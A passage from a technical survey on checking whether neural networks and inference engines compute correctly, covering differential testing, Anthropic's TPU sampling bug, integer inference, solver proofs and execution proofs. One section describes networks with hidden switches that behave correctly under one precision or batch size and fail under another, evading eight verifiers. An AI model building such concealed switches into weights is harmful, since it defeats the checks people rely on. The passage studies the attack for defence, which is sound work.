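The tester can also compare the intermediate results of two engines, much as a lockstep comparison does for Loom. An ordinary model has no exact match to look for, and small differences grow as they pass through the layers. Pham and colleagues therefore look for a sudden increase. If d₀ is the largest difference going into a layer and d₁ is the difference coming out, they calculate

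(d₁ − d₀) / (d₀ + 0.0000001).

A rise in the difference from 0.001 to 0.002 is a relative increase of about 1, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 is a relative increase of about 99. The layer with the 99-fold increase is a much better place to start looking, even if later layers have larger differences.

In a modern language model, it is harder to tell which values correspond. Attention uses three sets of numbers called queries, keys and values. The Transformers library calculates them in three separate operations, while vLLM uses one combined operation. In an example from Gu, Zhang and colleagues, the three results have widths of 1,024, 512 and 512, so the tester must join them into one table of width 2,048 to compare them with vLLM's output. Joining them in the wrong order would cause a mismatch that looks like a fault in the engine.

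EKKA, which comes from the University of Washington and Amazon Web Services, uses a language model to do this work:

1. It matches the components of the two engines by reading their code.
2. It writes a short program that puts each pair of outputs into the same form.
3. It calculates the error ratio for each pair, in the order in which the components run.
4. It reports the first component after which the ratio stays high.

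The last rule helps filter out mistakes in the matching, because these usually raise the ratio for only one component, while a real fault also affects the components that follow.

On 17 known bugs in vLLM and SGLang, EKKA listed the right component among its top three candidates 80% of the time on the first attempt. It did better than two general coding agents, and each diagnosis cost about $30. EKKA also diagnosed four open bugs, which the developers confirmed, although one of these is among the 17. Most of the difficulty lies in lining up the outputs. First-attempt success on nine of the bugs fell from 84% to 39% when the researchers removed the tools and examples that help with this.

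The selection of bugs probably favours EKKA, because the researchers left out bugs that they couldn't easily reproduce, and the method is less suitable for faults that depend on timing or damaged hardware. Some faults also lie outside the part that the tester compares. In one of the four open bugs, vLLM left out the token that marks the beginning of a text for Gemma 3. If the tester had given both engines the same list of tokens, the comparison would have missed this fault, because the engines would not have converted the text into tokens separately. Some tests should therefore start from the original text.

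### A fault that depended on batch size

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One affected how the system chose the next token on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Claude calculates a probability for each possible token, discards the least likely ones and picks randomly from the rest. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Errors among very unlikely tokens would have been harmless, but the method sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

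In December 2024, Anthropic had already seen the most likely token disappear. Engineers traced this to calculations in 16-bit and 32-bit precision, which could give different results for which token was most likely. They added a workaround that also happened to hide the fault in the approximate method. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, and the hidden fault began to affect users.

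The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small test program reproduced the bug on TPUs, while the same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

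A comparison of the model's raw scores could have missed this fault, because the fault occurred after the model calculated them. A tester should also compare the list of tokens that remain before the random choice, using the same batch sizes as the real service and with debugging tools off. Even without a second engine, a tester can check that the most likely token is on the list, as it must always be.

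### Exact equality with integers

Integer-only inference avoids the rounding problem by running the model entirely on integers. Before the model runs, a conversion program replaces each weight with a small integer and records a scale. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37. The engine multiplies these integers by the integers that represent the input and adds the products.

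In integer arithmetic, the sum of 256, 1 and 1 is 258 in any order. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products of two eight-bit numbers, so even long sums stay exact. Batch size and the number of cores therefore no longer affect the result.

After each sum, the engine has to scale the result back down to a small integer, and the definition must specify how to round. If one engine rounds 2.5 to 2 and another rounds it to 3, they will disagree even though all their additions were exact. Both engines must also use the same integer formulas or lookup tables to calculate the exponentials in attention and the square roots in other operations. Many models described as eight-bit still use floating-point numbers for some of these steps, so exact agreement isn't guaranteed.

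If a model's computation is completely defined in integer arithmetic, a tester can write a plain reference implementation and require an optimised engine to match every value exactly. Any difference then means that one of the two has an error or that the definition has a gap. Chawla and Dhiman compared their compiled story-writer with an integer version in this way.

Converting the model to integers can still make it worse, and two integer engines would reproduce that loss exactly. The tester therefore also has to compare the integer model with the original floating-point model, checking that their scores agree within a tolerance and measuring how well each performs its task.

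## What agreement establishes, and what proof adds

Suppose a tester runs a network and an interpreter on a set of inputs T and finds no difference. If N(x) is the network's result for input x and I(x) is the interpreter's, the tester knows that

N(x) = I(x) for every x in T

on the software and hardware used for the test. An input can be a pair of numbers or a whole program with its data. Most people want a stronger conclusion than this, and each stronger conclusion needs an extra premise:

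| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| The network is correct on the tested inputs | The interpreter is correct on them |
| The network is correct on untested inputs | T contains every input, or some argument connects the tested inputs with the rest |
| The network is correct when deployed | The deployed copy gives the same results as the tested copy |
| The network uses the same method as the interpreter | Evidence about its internal steps rules out other methods |

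### How each conclusion can fail

The interpreter may contain the same mistake as the network. Suppose subtraction wraps around in Loom's definition, so that −128 minus 1 is 127. If whoever wrote both programs believes the result is −128, the programs will agree on all 256 inputs but both will be wrong on −128.

A lookup table shows the problem with untested inputs. It can be a real network with one hidden layer. To subtract two eight-bit numbers, it takes 16 digits of −1 or +1 as its input, x. For each pair of numbers it has stored, with digits k, it has one unit that computes

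ReLU(k · x − 15).

If x matches the stored pair, k · x is 16 and the unit returns 1. Otherwise, k · x is at most 14 and the unit returns 0. The output layer multiplies each unit's output by its stored answer and adds the results. With 25 units, this network can store the 25 boundary pairs used earlier to test subtraction and pass all 25 tests. It returns 0 for every other pair, which is right only when the two numbers are equal, so it is wrong on 65,260 of the 65,536 pairs, or 99.6%. The learned histogram program with no column for 7 had a much milder form of the same problem.

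Suppose the table grows to 65,536 units and stores the answer for every pair of eight-bit numbers. It agrees with the interpreter on all of them, so it is a correct eight-bit subtractor, even though it looks up each answer instead of calculating it. The difference matters to someone who wants to extend the network to 16-bit numbers, because the table would need 4.3 billion units, while Loom's formula would need only twice as many thresholds.

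A network that passes its tests can still fail in use if its number format changes. One network by Bhattacharjee and colleagues finds shortest paths in a graph and stores each distance d as 4,096 − d. A distance of 5 becomes 4,091, which 32-bit numbers hold exactly. The 16-bit format float16 can hold only even numbers in that range, so 4,091 rounds to 4,092 and the distance comes out as 4. In float16 the network is wrong from the first step of a path, and 32-bit tests would not reveal the error.

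### What a disagreement proves

When the two results should match exactly, a disagreement always reveals something to correct, even if the tester doesn't assume that the interpreter is correct, that the two programs are independent or that the inputs are typical. If the definition requires one result for x and N(x) differs from I(x), at least one of the two is wrong, though the fault may lie in the loader or the decoder. If the definition allows both results or doesn't cover the case, the definition is unclear. For an ordinary trained model, a disagreement may not reveal a fault, because two correct engines can differ by rounding.

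Agreement on single steps can also support a more general conclusion than agreement on final answers. Loom uses the same weights for every program, so if a forward pass gave the right table from every valid starting table, every valid program would run correctly, because the first table is right and each right table leads to another. A lockstep test of a 1,000-step program checks up to 1,000 cases of this claim about single steps. There are too many tables to test them all, so establishing the claim requires a proof, but a proof about one step would cover programs of any length.

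### What Loom's tests support

According to Turkcan, the transformer and the interpreter "produce identical results on all tested programs". The claim covers a finite set of tests, and the reported results support it. But Turkcan doesn't say whether "results" means final answers or the whole memory, or which of the three table sizes the tests used.

The paper's conclusion is broader, describing the architecture as verified on three software paths and one hardware platform. The evidence for these four is very uneven:

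| Path | Reported result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on a standard engine | Passes 111 tests | The weights and ordinary attention give the expected results on these tests |
| Transformer on the leaner engine | Passes the same 111 | Simplified attention and skipping the zero weights make no difference on these tests |
| Interpreter | Passes the same 111 | Ordinary code for the instruction set gives the same results on these tests |
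| Transformer on the programmable chip | Passes one increment | The chip can execute one instruction correctly |

The two engines share their weights, and all three software paths share a compiler, so their matching results are not three independent pieces of evidence. The suite is good evidence that Loom's ordinary operations work, but since Turkcan chose the tests by hand, it gives no numerical limit on the failure rate.

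In the hardware test, the chip changed a 5 in memory to 6 and advanced the program counter from 192 to 193. Executing this instruction involves fetching it, reading the operand, subtracting −1, writing the result and working out the next address, but a chip that always returned 6 and 193 would also pass. The test didn't include a taken branch, a pointer operation, a swap or a halt. It would also miss the faulty condition D > −8, because that fault affects an increment of 7 but not of 5.

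The counter value is also puzzling. Instructions start at column 192 in the 512-column version of Loom, but Turkcan reports that the chip uses the 1,024-column version. Column 192 can hold an instruction in that version too, so the test may be valid, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

The leaner engine's results support the chip's simplified attention rule, but they don't show that the chip's circuits carry out the rule correctly. Showing that would require running the full suite on the chip, which has so far executed one instruction correctly.

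### Proving agreement with a symbolic program

The solver check described for Loom's subtraction circuit also works on parts of some larger networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies it to a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit consists of a few of the model's connections, with all the others set to zero. The task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the reference is a short program that copies the type of the opening mark.

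Ordinary attention is hard for solvers because it multiplies unknown quantities together. Somani therefore changed the model before trying to prove anything about it:

1. Simpler functions replaced the usual ones in the attention and feedforward parts.
2. Further training removed all 25 normalisation steps, which rescale values inside the model.
3. Small programs replaced selected attention heads and picked positions in the text by a fixed rule.
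4. A last round of training adjusted only the weights that read the programs' output.

The final circuit has three connections. They run from the word embeddings to the first feedforward layer, then to one of the programmed heads, and finally to the scores for the two marks. In 67 seconds, Somani verified four properties over 1,280 prompts, half for each type of mark:

- The circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program on every prompt.
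- Changes to the text that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice.
- Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Small changes to the circuit's final internal values don't affect the choice.

Running all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the first property, as Somani acknowledges. The last one needs a proof because there are infinitely many possible changes. Let m be the lead of the chosen mark's score over the other's, and let u and v be the weights that produce the two scores. If each internal value changes by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε Σ|u_i − v_i|. The choice is therefore safe if

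m > ε Σ|u_i − v_i|.

With a lead of 0.3 and a sum of 10, for example, any ε below 0.03 is safe. Somani proved the property for ε = 0.01 on every prompt, and the least secure prompt would have allowed about 0.015.

The result covers only these prompts and the choice between two marks. The solver also found that the circuit fails on an input outside the domain. Earlier attempts to find circuits in the unmodified attention heads show why the stated domain matters. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit that was perfect on the 256 prompts used to select it got 9 of 256 new prompts wrong. A later one, selected on 512 prompts, got one of 256 wrong. A third got all 512 new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

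### Right answers by another route

Somani also found a network that reaches the right answers by an unexpected method. In an earlier version, programs replaced two attention heads, and further training then adjusted the whole model. The model chose the right mark on every prompt, but when Somani removed both programs, none of its choices changed.

Part of this second route existed before any programs were added. With the same two heads turned off, the original model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right. The final method prevents training from creating a new route, because it adjusts only weights that have no effect when the programs are off. It leaves the old route in place, and the finished model still gets 1,256 prompts right without its programmed heads. The proof describes how the three-connection circuit works, but the complete model can reach most of the same answers without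 that circuit.

A tester can check whether a component contributes to the answers by turning it off and seeing whether they change. If they don't, another route may be producing the same answers, and the tester should look for it before drawing a conclusion about the method.

### Inputs of any length, and references that are networks

Unlike a list of 1,280 prompts, some proofs cover inputs of every length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, studied C-RASP, a small language of counting rules that describes computations transformers can learn. A C-RASP program reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The researchers translated these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and used the Kind2 checker to find out whether two programs accept exactly the same strings.

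One program for recognising balanced brackets requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and also checks that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Another only compares the totals. Both accept `[]` and `[[]]` and reject `[[`, but only the second accepts `][`. Given two programs, the checker can return a string on which they differ or prove that no such string exists at any length.

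Jiang and colleagues used equivalence checking to simplify programs. Their software proposes a simpler program, checks whether it is equivalent to the original, and adds any counterexample to its list of examples before trying again. It found an equivalent program for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit. Checking took 10 to 91 seconds in total per language. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. The proofs are also about programs, not trained weights, so applying one to a transformer requires first showing that the transformer computes the program.

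Sometimes the reference is another network. Engineers often prune a network, removing some of its weights to make it smaller, and want to know that it still behaves like the original. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove limits on the difference between two such networks by tracking that difference from layer to layer. Suppose one network computes x and the other 0.99x, for x between 0 and 10. A verifier that considers the two output ranges separately can prove only that the difference lies between −9.9 and 10, while one that tracks the difference itself, 0.01x, can prove that it is at most 0.1.

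On pruned networks that classify particle data for the CERN physics laboratory, their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. Tracking differences between the networks doesn't help in general when the question is whether both choose the same label, so the researchers propose checking this only on inputs where the reference is confident. In the worst case, the computation needed to answer any of these questions probably grows exponentially with network size. Even when a proof succeeds, the second network inherits any mistakes in the original.

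### When the deployed network differs from the proof

Many proofs describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warned that this difference can invalidate a verifier's guarantee and showed how to construct images that exploit it.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed network can produce. A theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, even if it handles its own rounding correctly.

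They demonstrated this with a network for recognising handwritten digits that contains a hidden switch. In its simplest form, the switch calculates

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. In one version, the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

Another switch detects the order of addition. It adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24, which gives 512. If 2^24 is added before the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding, and the result is 0. An easier version of this switch responded to batch size. On a graphics card with the PyTorch library, accuracy was 0.11% for one image at a time and 98.11% for ten at a time.

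Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch. None of the eight set-ups the researchers ran triggered the hardest switch, but a permitted order of addition would. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident, so the attack matters most when the tester doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights.

The researchers don't offer a practically sound verifier. They argue that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of addition and known rounding rules. So even after a proof has covered inputs that nobody ran, it is useful to compare the deployed system with an interpreter, because the comparison includes the real hardware.

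Somani's proof has this gap too, because it uses exact fractions. Comparisons with the running model showed differences of at most about 0.00000001 in the two scores. This is reassuring for the tested set-up but isn't a proof for every engine.

### Networks that never need to round

Bhattacharjee and colleagues closed the gap for most of their small networks by proving that rounding never occurs. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. For a neuron with inputs x_j, weights w_j and bias b, they calculate

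M = Σ|w_j x_j| + |b|.

They measure M in units of the smallest binary fraction that the layer needs, so that every term is a whole number. If M is at most 2^24 for every neuron and every input in the domain, the 32-bit network can represent every partial sum exactly, so it gets the right sums whatever the order of addition. The first switch by Szász and colleagues fails this condition because its terms add up to 2^25 + 1.

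Loom's subtraction layer would meet the condition easily, since its sums reach only a few thousand once the digits are exactly −1 or +1. The condition doesn't cover Loom's attention layers, because they use exponentials. A proof for the whole network would also need limits on the attention error, such as the one calculated earlier for address matching.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of 15 networks exact on every input in a stated domain, in about a minute or less each. They ran every input for some networks and used a shortcut for others. For example, one network checks the last digit of a card number, and there are 10^16 possible 16-digit numbers. Many different beginnings of a number leave the network's running sums and the correct checksum in the same state, so they only had to follow each of the 145 distinct states once. The proof took 0.1 seconds.

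The shortest-path network needed an argument by induction. At each round, a node should keep the larger of its own stored value and the best value offered by a neighbour. The researchers checked this rule on all 17 million possible pairs of values. Induction over the rounds then extends the result to graphs of every size, provided the network runs for enough rounds and the edge lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

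The network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but the proof also revealed that it outputs 4,096 for any distance above 4,096. On a path with edges of length 5, it should therefore be right for 819 steps and wrong at step 820, and a run confirmed this.

The researchers compared their proofs with random testing by changing one weight at a time. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong, while the proof methods gave the right verdict on every change. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote networks for 30 new specifications, and 25 of its first attempts were provably exact. The other five calculated taxes and came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar tested.

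These methods work because the networks are small and most of their weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions. None of the certified networks is a transformer. The guarantee no longer holds if an engine switches to 16-bit arithmetic, and a network can give wrong answers without warning outside the stated domain. A proof also can't correct the specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network that correctly implements an outdated tax schedule would pass just as easily.

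### Certificates that record measurements

A "certificate" can also be much weaker than a proof. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) describes certificates for the layers, or "blocks", of trained language models. The software runs the model on a few prompts and records each block's inputs and outputs. It then copies the block's weights into a second, simpler interpreter and replays the recorded inputs. The certificate contains the measured errors, along with cryptographic hashes that show whether the files have been changed.

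A block passes if at least 94% of its outputs are within 0.01 of the original and the effect on the model's predictions is small. Like the comparisons for ordinary trained models, this test compares two engines with the same weights, and other people can repeat it. Andric describes the certificates as evidence about the recorded prompts, not as formal proofs.

For GPT-2 small, the reported errors were around 0.0000002 on two prompts. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Andric rebuilt all 22 blocks and ran ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. The rebuilt model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, differed from the original's by 0.00006. The method also worked on three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B.

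Andric does prove one general result, using the proof checker Lean. Let ε_i be the largest error of block i on any input, and let L_j be the most by which block j can magnify a difference. The error of the whole model is then at most

Σ ε_i × (the product of L_j over all later blocks).

The theorem is correct, but its premises are hard to establish and its limit is far too loose. Andric measured ε_i only on the recorded prompts. The calculated values of L_j for five blocks of TinyLlama range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Even at 160,000 per block, the limit allows an error of 0.002 to grow to about 50 million after two more blocks. The largest difference observed in one replay was about 2, so for now the measurements are much more informative than the proved limit.

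### Proof that a program ran

A cryptographic proof of execution lets someone who receives a result from another person's computer check that the reported run followed the rules of the instruction set, without trusting that person. AbdelStark's *Transformer VM*, the documentation for llm-provable-computer, describes a system that uses a STARK, a type of proof that relies on hashes and needs no secret set-up.

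The prover first records a trace, a table with one row for the machine's state after each instruction. The rules of the instruction set become equations between neighbouring rows. For an instruction that adds 1 to the accumulator A, the equation is

A_next − A − 1 = 0.

Other equations fix the first and last rows. The prover turns the table's columns into polynomials and uses hashes to commit to their values. If any row breaks a rule, the equations fail at most of the points the verifier might check, so a few random checks expose a false trace with high probability.

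The proof shows that the trace obeys the instruction set, but not that the transformer's attention and feedforward layers produced it. AbdelStark checks that separately, with the lockstep comparison described earlier. The software runs the comparison before making a proof, and the verifier repeats it. A STARK can normally be checked faster than the program can be run, but the verifier loses that advantage by repeating both runs.

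The proof also depends on the rules being right. For example, the definition of the comparison instruction CMP has two reasonable readings, and a proof for a program that used CMP would show only that the run followed the reading written into the equations. The public proofs don't yet fully cover comparison and bitwise instructions, and they support only the simplest of the project's three attention modes, which always selects the single best match.

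Making a proof takes much longer than running the program. The Fibonacci example runs in about 10 milliseconds, but proving it takes 7 to 12 seconds with the default settings. Those settings are suitable only for demonstrations because they offer an estimated 4 bits of security, which means someone could forge a proof in about 2^4 = 16 attempts. The project's "production" settings raise this to 32 bits and take about 29 seconds. The strongest settings with a published time reach 48 bits in 61 seconds, but the software's strict mode requires 80 bits.

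### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One exact disagreement | The network, the reference, the test set-up or the definition needs correcting | Which one |
| Agreement on hand-picked tests | The results are equal on those tests | Other inputs and shared mistakes |
| Agreement on random tests | The two paths rarely differ on inputs drawn in the same way | Rare failures and other kinds of input |
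| Agreement on every input in a domain | The results are equal throughout that domain | Shared mistakes and other engines |
| Lockstep agreement | The compared states are equal after every instruction in those runs | How the network computes each step |
| Answers change when a component is off | The component contributes to those answers | Whether other routes exist |
| Solver proof with exact numbers, as by Somani or Jiang and colleagues | The circuit or program matches its reference throughout the stated domain | Rounding in the deployed network |
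| Proof that includes rounding, as by Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The network is exact in 32-bit arithmetic throughout the stated domain | Mistakes in the specification and other number formats |
| Replayable measurement, as by Andric | A second interpreter gives the recorded errors on the recorded prompts | Other prompts |
| Proof of execution, as by AbdelStark | The reported run follows the encoded instruction rules | Whether the transformer produced the run and whether the program does what its author intended |
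| One increment on Loom's chip | The chip executed that instruction correctly | Everything else the chip should do |
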